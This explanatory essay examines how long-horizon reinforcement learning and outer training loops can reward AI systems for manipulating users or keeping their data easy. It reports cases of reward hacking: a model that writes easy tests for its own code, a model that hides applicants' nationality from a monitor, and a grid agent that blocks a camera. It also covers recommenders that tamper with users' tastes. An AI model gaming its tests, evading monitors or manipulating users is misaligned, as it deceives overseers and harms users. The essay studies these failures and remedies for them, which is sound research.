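A calculator that avoids hard sums is a similar case. If a company penalised wrong answers but discarded every answer that came out as an error, its network could learn to return errors on the sums it was most likely to get wrong. Users would probably stop sending those sums, but returning errors would reduce the penalties even if they didn't, so training that ignores later effects wouldn't prevent it.

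Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will complain. But users can complain only about faults they notice.

### Learning from whole histories

Reinforcement learning over a user's whole history does take the discouraging message's later effects into account. Suppose a user sends a hard sum, and the network gets 80% of hard sums and 98% of easy ones right. Sending the message lowers the network's score by 0.05 points now but has a 50% chance of moving the user to easy sums permanently.

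A user who switches brings 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 more points per question. Since only half of them switch, the expected gain is 0.09 for each later question. With a discount rate of g, the weights on all later questions add up to g/(1 − g), so the message pays when

0.09 × g/(1 − g) > 0.05.

Multiplying out gives 0.14g > 0.05, so g must be above about 0.36.

| Discount rate g | Expected later gain | Net gain from the message |
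|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 8.91 | 8.86 |

In reinforcement learning, g is commonly 0.9 or higher, so an ordinary setting would favour the message by a wide margin. If the first message fails, the network can try again with the next hard sum. At g = 0.9, repeating the message until the user gives in yields a net gain of 1.38 points, though it would feel like nagging to users.

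The result depends on whether the company scores the calculator by total points or by the average per question. If it uses the total, a user who keeps sending hard sums would add 0.80 × 9 = 7.2 future points at g = 0.9, so the message no longer raises the score if it also makes more than about 11% of users quit. If it uses the average, losing a user with hard sums raises the score, so those departures no longer offset the message's gains.

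For training to reinforce the message, the network must also send it sometimes by chance, and the later gain in performance must stand out from the ordinary variation in what people ask.

Developers still have good reasons to reward later effects. A clarifying question may look useless on its own but save the user several corrections. *CollabLLM* (2025) therefore simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the model for the reply's effect on the whole conversation. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), a method that also learned from a conversation's long-term reward did best with both simulated children and simulated experts, while the alternatives suited only one group.

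*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant on the total return of a conversation, which is a reward for completing the task minus a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. The penalty is meant to save the user effort, but a reply that made the user give up would also reduce it. The reward for completing the task therefore has to be larger than the penalty the assistant would avoid by making the user quit. All three methods optimize for results within a conversation, which is much shorter than the months one person might spend doing sums on a calculator.

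### What a network could do with digits alone

A calculator that outputs only numbers can't send its users a written threat, but it could give them wrong answers. If one of its outputs counts as an error, it could also return an error instead of an answer. If its design lets it vary how long it computes, it could make users wait.

A deliberately wrong answer to a hard sum loses an expected 0.80 points, 16 times the loss from the message. If it has a probability p of moving the user to easy sums, it produces a net gain when p × 0.18 × g/(1 − g) is more than 0.80. One wrong answer would therefore have to move about 49% of users to easy sums at g = 0.9, but only about 4.5% at g = 0.99.

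People can react to a wrong answer only if they notice it, and often they don't. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to certain problems. They counted a student as suspicious if the student retyped the sum or overrode the calculator with the correct result. In their first study, half of the 240 students got the faulty calculator, whose wrong answers were 15% too high. The second study had 120 students and much larger errors.

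| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Calculator users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 (first study) | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (first study) | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1,994 − 1,942 (second study) | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (second study) | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 (second study) | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
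| 0.5 × 0.9 (second study) | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Students with better number skills noticed more errors. So did students in the second study who were given the subtraction and division as everyday problems, such as finding a grandmother's age, which the calculator gave as 114. A third study, with 122 students, offered high scorers a chance to win a gift card. The students' maths scores improved as a result, but they were not significantly more suspicious than the students in the second study.

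Students who became suspicious did not use the calculator significantly less on later problems. This is evidence that giving wrong answers is a poor way to change behaviour, although the students had a short set of problems to work through and could not choose easier ones. Undetected errors are also most common on difficult problems, which the network would gain from discouraging. For example, a user may not notice a wrong answer to a long division.

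Delaying answers also looks like a weak way to pressure users. In the first study, making some students wait four seconds for each answer had no significant effect on their suspicion or on how often they used the calculator. But LaCour and colleagues point out that nobody was under time pressure, and that delay did have an effect in an earlier experiment where speed affected participants' pay.

Users can't miss a refusal, so it is the strongest of the three. Training penalizes a refusal as much as a wrong answer if the company scores it as one, and not at all if the company leaves refusals out of the scoring.

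A network that can write free text can spell out a threat, and it can discourage the user while still giving the right answer. Giving the right answer reduces the penalty from 0.80 to 0.05, so at g = 0.9 the message needs to convert only about 3% of users instead of 49%.

But a network trained only on sums has learned no language. There are about 10⁴³ strings of 30 letters and spaces, and almost none of them would discourage anyone, so random trial would be very unlikely to find a threat. It could easily find the most discouraging of ten ready-made messages, though.

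### Myopic training as a remedy

Setting g to 0 makes the message a plain loss, but it also removes the credit for helpful foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep some of that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains the network only on the reward for the current step, which combines the immediate score with an approval score from an overseer who judges how useful the step will be later. The overseer must predict the consequences rather than wait to observe them.

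In the calculator, a reviewer would rate each message before seeing how users react. A tip on splitting a long division into smaller steps might receive 0.10 points of approval, more than its penalty of 0.05. The discouraging message would receive none, no matter how much it would have raised next month's accuracy. The network could therefore learn to help people over time, but only in ways that the reviewer understands and endorses.

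Farquhar and colleagues use the causal-diagram test to show that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the two parts of its current reward. One of those parts is the reviewer's approval, so a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the reviewer.

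They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write very easy tests, so it earned a high reward for code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code. This is a form of the calculator's problem, because the model raised its score by making its own tests easier.

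In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. The model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this.

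The third was a simple grid world, monitored by a camera, in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. An agent trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in two boxes for double the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

MONA almost always yields less measured reward than ordinary training, and it rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They judged in 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and recommended closer monitoring first. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as flattering the user or returning an error that nobody scores. It removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that got a goal from some other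 part of its training could still plan ahead.

Training that is even slightly less myopic can bring the problem back. If training counts just one later question at full weight, the message gains 0.09 and loses 0.05, for a net gain of 0.04. The same happens if the company treats a whole session as one step, because everything in the session then counts as immediate.

Later effects can also influence training again through the approval score. When Farquhar and colleagues based the score on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. A calculator company would make the same mistake if its reviewers looked up next month's accuracy before rating a message. Reviewers who tried to predict that accuracy, instead of asking whether the message helped the user, could also approve the discouraging message.

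Real reviewers are expensive, so a company would probably train a second model to imitate them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid world. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while those trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best trained approver, the agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent trained long enough to be good at the task might still learn to cheat.

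## Training procedures that reward keeping the data easy

Myopic training stops an update from crediting an answer with its later effects. But companies usually use other procedures to choose what the network trains on next, search for better settings and compare versions. These procedures can run over days or months, long enough to favour a network because its data stayed easy.

### A classifier that stops short of mastery

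The four conditions are based on Stuart Armstrong's two requirements for manipulation. In *Plausibly, almost every powerful algorithm would be manipulative*, Armstrong applies those requirements to a system that seems as harmless as a calculator, an image classifier that only estimates the probability that a picture shows skin cancer. He suspects that a sufficiently powerful classifier would manipulate its programmers.

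In his example, the programmers have a large stock of slightly different datasets and train the classifier on ten at once. When the error rate on one stays below 0.1 for a few runs, they replace it with a new one. A second network chooses many of the *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the size of each gradient step. It adjusts them to improve the average error from day to day, not just from run to run.

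Suppose the error on all ten datasets has fallen to 0.11. If the error on one of them then drops below 0.1, the programmers replace it with a new dataset, on which the error might be 0.5. The average rises to (9 × 0.11 + 0.5)/10 = 0.149. The error on the new dataset will fall in time, but then the programmers will replace that one too. If errors fall steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 and the ten datasets are at different stages, the average will stay near 0.3 for as long as there are new datasets to add. Settings that prevent the classifier from getting below 0.1 therefore produce a much lower long-run average error than settings that let it learn properly.

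In Armstrong's other example, a safety measure makes the system train on a single dataset if the error on it suddenly doubles, until the error comes down. Suppose the error is 0.5 on nine datasets and 0.15 on the tenth, for an average of 0.465. If the error on the tenth jumps to 0.30, the system temporarily drops the other nine and the running average falls to 0.30, so doing worse on the easiest dataset improves the score.

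Under the safety measure, the system also calls the programmers if the error doesn't come down. Armstrong points out that this could favour settings that bring the programmers in often or settings that keep them away, depending on how the system computes the error rate once they arrive. The same could happen with a calculator network if its makers trained it on ten kinds of sums and dropped each kind once the network had mastered it.

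One objection from commenters was that gradient descent would not find this behaviour, because each step depends only on the loss on the current batch of images. A step that lowers the error from 0.11 to 0.10 reduces that loss, whatever the programmers do next. Armstrong accepted this for the sake of simplicity and asked readers to imagine an evolutionary search over the hyperparameters instead. Another commenter replied that even an evolutionary search is myopic if it compares candidates only on the current batch, and that it would have to compare them on a longer record to favour stalling.

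Another objection was that few real systems use a far-sighted network to choose their settings. Armstrong agreed that this was just one example, which he picked because it makes the effect easy to see. He also conceded that manipulation is much less likely when training treats each episode separately, but said one has to be sure that no outer loop is also running. A commenter suggested that a fixed training protocol would solve the problem, and the reply was that a fixed protocol can include the rule for replacing datasets. A fixed list of sums gives much stronger protection than a fixed rule for choosing them, because the rule's choices can depend on what the network does.

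The original title claimed that almost every powerful algorithm "would be" manipulative. Armstrong reworded the title and introduction after a commenter objected that the argument didn't prove this. His examples support the narrower claim that a sensible-looking rule for managing training data can reward poor performance if some process optimises the average over a long enough time.

Another commenter recalled a similar case in a real selection process, from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves there. Ofria then made the test's inputs match the normal ones, and the programs evolved to sometimes skip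 the tasks that sped up copying, so many of them passed. This required no planning by the programs, because Ofria's rule deleted those that were fast in the test and left those that were fast only outside it.

### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop can have this effect on neural networks. The project began with a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. A University of Cambridge seminar notice illustrates its argument with a program that predicts when someone will want coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, then learns to wake them when they try to sleep in.

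The main outer loop in the 2020 experiments is *population-based training*, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). It works as follows:

1. Train many networks in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters.
2. After a set number of training steps, called the *interval*, measure how well each network performs.
3. Replace the worst networks with copies of the best. Krueger and colleagues replaced the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%.
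4. Change the hyperparameters slightly at random and go back to training.

The measure in step 2 can differ from the loss that gradient descent reduces. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with an example in which two weights start at 0.9 and the aim is to maximise 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One training run can shrink only the first weight, and another can shrink only the second. On its own, each run ends with one weight at 0 and the other at 0.9, which gives 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If a run copies the other's weights partway through and keeps its own settings, it can shrink the weight that the other run left alone. An outer loop that measures the true result will keep the runs that benefit from this copying.

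The outer loop can therefore improve a quantity that the gradient steps don't optimize. Engineers want this when the quantity is, for example, translation quality. In a calculator business, the quantity could be monthly accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues chose population-based training because it gives the outer loop more control than most automatic tuning methods. It copies weights as well as settings, so it can directly select a network that makes its own data easier. It also intervenes many times during a single training run.

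### A prediction task with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues call their two simplest experiments unit tests, a programmers' term for small checks of a single property. In each, the network can improve its later scores by doing worse now. A training procedure passes if the network it trains does not do this.

In the supervised test, the network has no inputs and predicts two random numbers in every round. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is always zero for both. But if the network predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round.

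The loss is squared error. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A network that always predicts zero has an average loss of 1 on each number, or 2 per round. A network that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on that number but none on the first. Its total loss is lower, at about 1.25 per round, even though it predicts the second number less accurately.

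Gradient descent on its own pulls the second prediction back towards zero, since the benefit comes only in the next round. With a step size of 0.01, a prediction of 0.6 shrinks by about 2% per step on average and drops below 0.5 after ten steps. An outer loop that compares networks more often than every ten steps can copy those with predictions above 0.5 before they drift back.

The results matched this reasoning. Networks trained without an outer loop passed the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with a large population and short intervals, without changing the loss function, networks often learned to predict more than 0.5.

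The shortcut appeared even with an interval of one round, when the outer loop measures only the current loss, because weights change slowly. A network that predicts more than 0.5 now probably did so in the previous round too, which gave it an easy first number in this round. The outer loop can therefore select it on its current loss alone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The other unit test is the prisoner's dilemma already mentioned, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

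| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation still counts as a failure, because the designers wanted an agent that ignores the future.

Krueger and colleagues give an example of how population-based training can sustain cooperation. Five agents cooperate until agent 1 starts to defect. The outer loop replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best after every round, and the agents get no other training. The table continues the example until no defectors remain.

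| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Other three | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 gets a copy of agent 2, so nothing changes |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 gets a copy of a cooperator, so nothing changes |
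| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

An agent benefits from defecting only once. After that, its own previous defection lowers its reward below the cooperators', and the outer loop replaces it.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two separate mechanisms. The outer loop might reward results over a longer period, or it might exploit the correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. They tested each mechanism with a procedure that had only that one. In the table below, *REINFORCE* is a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, and all the agents have a discount rate of zero.

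| How the agent learns | Outer loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | Almost never learns to cooperate |
| REINFORCE | Population-based training | Often cooperates if the population is large and the interval short, even at one round |
| REINFORCE | A second REINFORCE learner that adds up the rewards in each interval | Can cooperate, but only if the interval is longer than one round |
| Q-learning | None | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs |

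Either mechanism is enough, but Krueger and colleagues had to set up the starting conditions to get the Q-learning result. They gave the agent a false memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without these changes, it always learned to defect. With them, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in some of the failed runs, even when they extended the experiment from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

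In population-based training, failures were more common with shorter intervals, because the outer loop ran more often, and with larger populations, because they were more likely to contain an unusual agent worth copying. Krueger and colleagues used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, far more than the number of calculator versions most companies would have.

### Moving the learners around

One proposed remedy is *context swapping*. Each learner starts with its own copy of the environment, and all the learners move to a different copy after every round. If a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit goes to the next learner to use that copy.

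In the prisoner's dilemma, this reverses the result of the five-agent example. Each round, a lone defector now enters an environment where the previous agent cooperated, so it earns 0.5. The cooperator that follows it earns −1. The outer loop copies the defector, so defection spreads through the population.

There must be more learners than rounds in an interval. Otherwise, a learner could improve an environment and return to it before the outer loop made its next comparison. The environments must also not affect one another. Under these conditions, context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop, and in every run it stopped Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. It was less effective with ten learners and an interval of one round, when agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

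### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple simulation of a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. In each round, a user arrives, the network recommends an article, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more loyal to the site in proportion to their interest in the recommended article, and they become more interested in articles like it.

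Loyalty determines how likely each type of user is to visit next. If one type's loyalty is 3 units above another's, its users are about 20 (e³) times as likely to arrive. Since every visit can add loyalty, a small early lead tends to grow. After a few hundred rounds, nearly all visitors usually belonged to a single type.

The simulation was designed to drift, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop of population-based training would increase the drift, not whether drift would occur. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks at a time, with and without the outer loop, and repeated this 20 times with matching random numbers. The outer loop selected networks for accuracy every ten rounds.

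The outer loop made the networks more accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Better recommendations alone can cause drift, because users see their favourite topics more often, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more drift above 60% accuracy and less drift at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong networks can exploit the incentive.

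The pattern held for other settings as long as the user types started out roughly equal in number and loyalty changed faster than interests. This supports the claim that an outer loop can add to drift, but the users follow two simple rules, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of its size on real news sites.

Context swapping did not work here. The environments started with identical users but soon diverged, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in the next. Swapping mainly made learning harder without the outer loop, and had no significant effect on the drift with it.

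Farquhar, Carey and Everitt came closest to a replication in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), where they ran a slightly modified version of the simulation 100 times. They found that context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end. Constantly changing environments slowed learning, but the networks eventually became more accurate, and accurate recommendations caused more drift. They also note that learners return to the same environments after a fixed number of rounds, which weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it.

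Their own method changes what the outer loop measures. In its simplest form, it scores each network as if users still had the interests they started with, so a network can't raise its score by making users' interests more predictable. Other forms estimate how interests would have developed under random recommendations or through a simple natural trend.

All three forms reduced the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. They did not stop the drift, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the thing the system affects is *stable*, meaning unlikely to change for the worse when nothing is pushing it.

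### Which outer loops would matter for a calculator

Few calculator companies would train a thousand networks in parallel, but many companies run an outer loop with a population of two when they use *A/B tests* on a product. They give version A to some users and version B to others, then keep the version that does better.

Suppose version A, the original app, gets 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard sums right, and 30% of the sums people enter are hard. Version B gets only 55% of hard sums right. Its mistakes discourage people from entering hard sums, which fall steadily from 30% to 15% of its questions over a month.

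| How the company compares the versions | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 87.3% | 85.8% | A |
| On the last day of the month, with each user keeping one version | 87.3% | 92.4% | B |
| On the last day, with a version chosen at random for every question | 90.2% | 89.1% | A |
| On the last day, with both versions scored as if 30% of sums were hard | 87.3% | 85.8% | A |

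Letting each user keep one version reveals the incentive, because a version that discourages its users from sending hard sums then receives fewer of them itself. Choosing a version at random for every question works like context swapping, since a user whom version B has discouraged also sends fewer hard sums to version A. In the table, the assumed share of hard sums falls to 22.5% for both versions, so the better calculator stays ahead. Swapping should cause fewer problems here than in the news simulation, because the right answer to a sum is the same for every user.

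Which version wins also depends on the length of the test. If the company averages accuracy from the first day, version A wins a one-week test, but version B has the higher average after about two weeks. In the unit tests, shorter intervals caused more failures, but the reward there came one round later. Users of a calculator may take weeks to change their habits, so a short test would end before version B gained anything from discouraging them.

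Researchers who use population-based training have good reasons to want longer intervals between comparisons. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent comparisons favour settings that help at once but prevent later improvement. Its method divides the population into groups with different intervals. In experiments with simulated robots, the fastest group compared its agents every million steps and the slowest every 50 million. Including longer intervals improved the robots' final performance. In a calculator product, longer intervals would also give the outer loop time to reward a network for losing users who enter hard sums.

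Automated tuning reveals the incentive to keep the data easy only if its score depends on sums from live users, not a saved list. Suppose a tuning program sets the network's time limit per sum to maximize accuracy on live users' sums. A very short limit would cause errors on hard sums, people would stop sending them, and average accuracy could rise. The program would then keep the short limit, even though the network had learned nothing about users.

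These outer loops are very unlikely to produce a written threat. An A/B test chooses between two versions, so it can at best halve a set of candidates. Selecting one particular message of 30 letters and spaces would take about 143 perfect halvings, or nearly twelve years of monthly tests. A/B tests are therefore much more likely to select a mild influence that someone has already put into one of the versions. An engineer who notices that hard sums are disappearing can also overrule the result.

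Scoring both versions on the same mix of sums removes most of the incentive if the categories are narrow enough. Suppose half of the hard sums are short divisions, which the network gets right 75% of the time, and half are long divisions, which it gets right 45% of the time. If everyone with long divisions leaves, accuracy on hard sums rises from 60% to 75%, and the overall score rises from 87.3% to 91.8%, even though the company still counts hard sums as 30% of the total. Testing on a saved list of sums prevents this, but only if the company uses the results to choose between versions.

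## Recommender systems that may change their users' tastes

Researchers usually cite the social media feed as a real example of a narrow system that might learn to change people. A feed is a *recommender system*, which picks posts, videos or articles for each user and is scored on how the user responds to them. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site showed that an outer loop can add to changes in users' interests. Two later simulations had no outer loop and gave the recommender itself credit for later clicks.

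### Why a predictable user is worth more

A company can train a feed to predict clicks or to get more of them, and predictable users help with both. Suppose a user clicks on half of all sports articles, apparently at random. The best possible forecast, 50%, has an average loss of 0.69 per article, using the same logarithmic loss as the arithmetic networks. If the user clicks on 90% of them, the best forecast has a loss of 0.33. A user who clicks on 10% is just as easy to predict, so a feed scored only on prediction gains as much from bored users as from keen ones, while a feed rewarded for clicks gains only from keen users.

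*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models a feed rewarded for engagement. Each article has a value to the user, and the chance that the user chooses it is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently the user follows their own tastes. If two articles have values of 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, for an average engagement of 0.73. A user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 0.98. The same two articles therefore produce a third more engagement from the more consistent user. Some tastes also produce more engagement because more content exists to satisfy them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

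Training rewards a recommender for changing its users' tastes only if the reward includes clicks after the next one. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation that no recommender can get a person addicted in a single step, but a capable one could do it over many. For example, it might steer people into a long video series that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it.

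*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes the usual industry practice as predicting the chance of a brief engagement with each item and showing the one that scores highest. This is close to myopic training, but some companies have moved away from it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest now uses rewards for later engagement in several parts of its service. One of these rewards credits a recommendation when people start using the site for things beyond their established interests. Someone who came for recipes and starts planning a garden may welcome the change, but this change in the user still raises the reward. The feedback condition therefore holds for at least some real feeds.

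### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender that manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement in the long run. Its causal diagram includes the user's opinions, which the system cannot observe. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. In the diagram, a path runs from each recommendation through the user's later opinions to later clicks, so the system can have an incentive to control those opinions.

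Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by changing opinions. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have taught it if recommendations had no effect on opinions. The second definition distinguishes a feed that happens to change people from one that training has shaped to change them.

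In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the recommender one way to change users' tastes, based on research which found that opposing views can polarise people. When it shows a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the other side, the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75.

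Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. Seven right-wing articles would get 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the chance of a click on left-wing articles to the maximum, so the remaining 23 recommendations would get about 17, for a total of about 18. A recommender trained only on the next click would never recommend the right-wing articles, because each one would get 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article.

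Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning and weighted later clicks almost as heavily as immediate ones. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three phases on users it had not been trained on. The centrist, whom this tactic did not affect, mostly got centrist articles.

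A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever got the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, since training produced tampering even though a safer policy received nearly as much reward. But because the advantage was so small, a real system with noisier data might not learn to tamper. Kasirzadeh and Evans used simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, which the larger networks in commercial systems may not do.

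### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle. An article has a value of 1 if it points in the same direction as a user's tastes, and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. All users' tastes start near 130°. Users choose most consistently when their tastes are near 80° or 270°. Their consistency, β, is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so a feed gets the most value from users whose tastes are near 270°. Users tend to adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one. They also have to choose an article every time.

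With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A feed trained for long-run engagement, with a discount rate of 0.99, drove them to the other point. A feed trained only for immediate engagement, with a discount rate of 0, pushed them the same way, but much less. Myopic training therefore reduced the feed's effect on users' tastes but did not prevent it. Similarly, myopic training would not stop a calculator from driving people away by being bad at long division.

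Carroll and colleagues judge whether a change is unwanted by scoring the articles users chose against three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. A user whose tastes have moved from 130° to 270° gets full value from an article at 270°, but that article is worth −0.77 by their original tastes. The researchers trained the penalised feeds on all three scores, weighted equally.

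| Training | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-run feed's engagement by about 30%, to below even that of the ordinary myopic feed. A company that depends on engagement would need a strong reason to accept that.

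A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer them. They trained a network on 7,500 records of simulated users' choices and used it to predict how tastes would develop under a new feed. When they trained the long-run feed on these predicted users, the penalty still raised its true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The network overestimated the total without the penalty, predicting 7.17 instead of 3.36, but it ranked the two feeds correctly. Its predictions relied on knowing roughly how tastes turn into choices, which nobody knows exactly for real people.

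In both simulations, the designers decided in advance that recommendations would change users and that some changes would increase the recommender's reward. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their setup so that reinforcement learning would act on this incentive. The results are good evidence that long-run training can find ways to increase reward by changing users when such ways exist. Field experiments are needed to test whether they exist with real people.

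### What real feeds do to opinions

For several years, the best experiments found no effect on users' views. In one, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views, as in the Meta study, but turning it on did. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of policy and news questions. For example, 25% of them called the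 criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected party loyalty or *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party).

The difference may come from the accounts people follow. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and people who turned it off kept following the accounts they already followed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar point about the Meta experiments, and adds that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people reshared after seeing them in an algorithmic feed. But only 24% of the participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may also react differently from other users.

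Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that showed people on X more or fewer hostile political posts for a week. This moved them by about 2 points on a 100-point scale of feelings towards the two parties. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points. The effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the US. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

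These results also cast doubt on whether a feed could polarise real people by showing them opposing views, as the recommender does in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. One of the five rankings replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of both parties, and the estimated effect was a slight fall in polarisation, though it was not significant on its own. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which subscribing to news from the other side slightly reduced polarisation. Such a feed might therefore make people less polarised.

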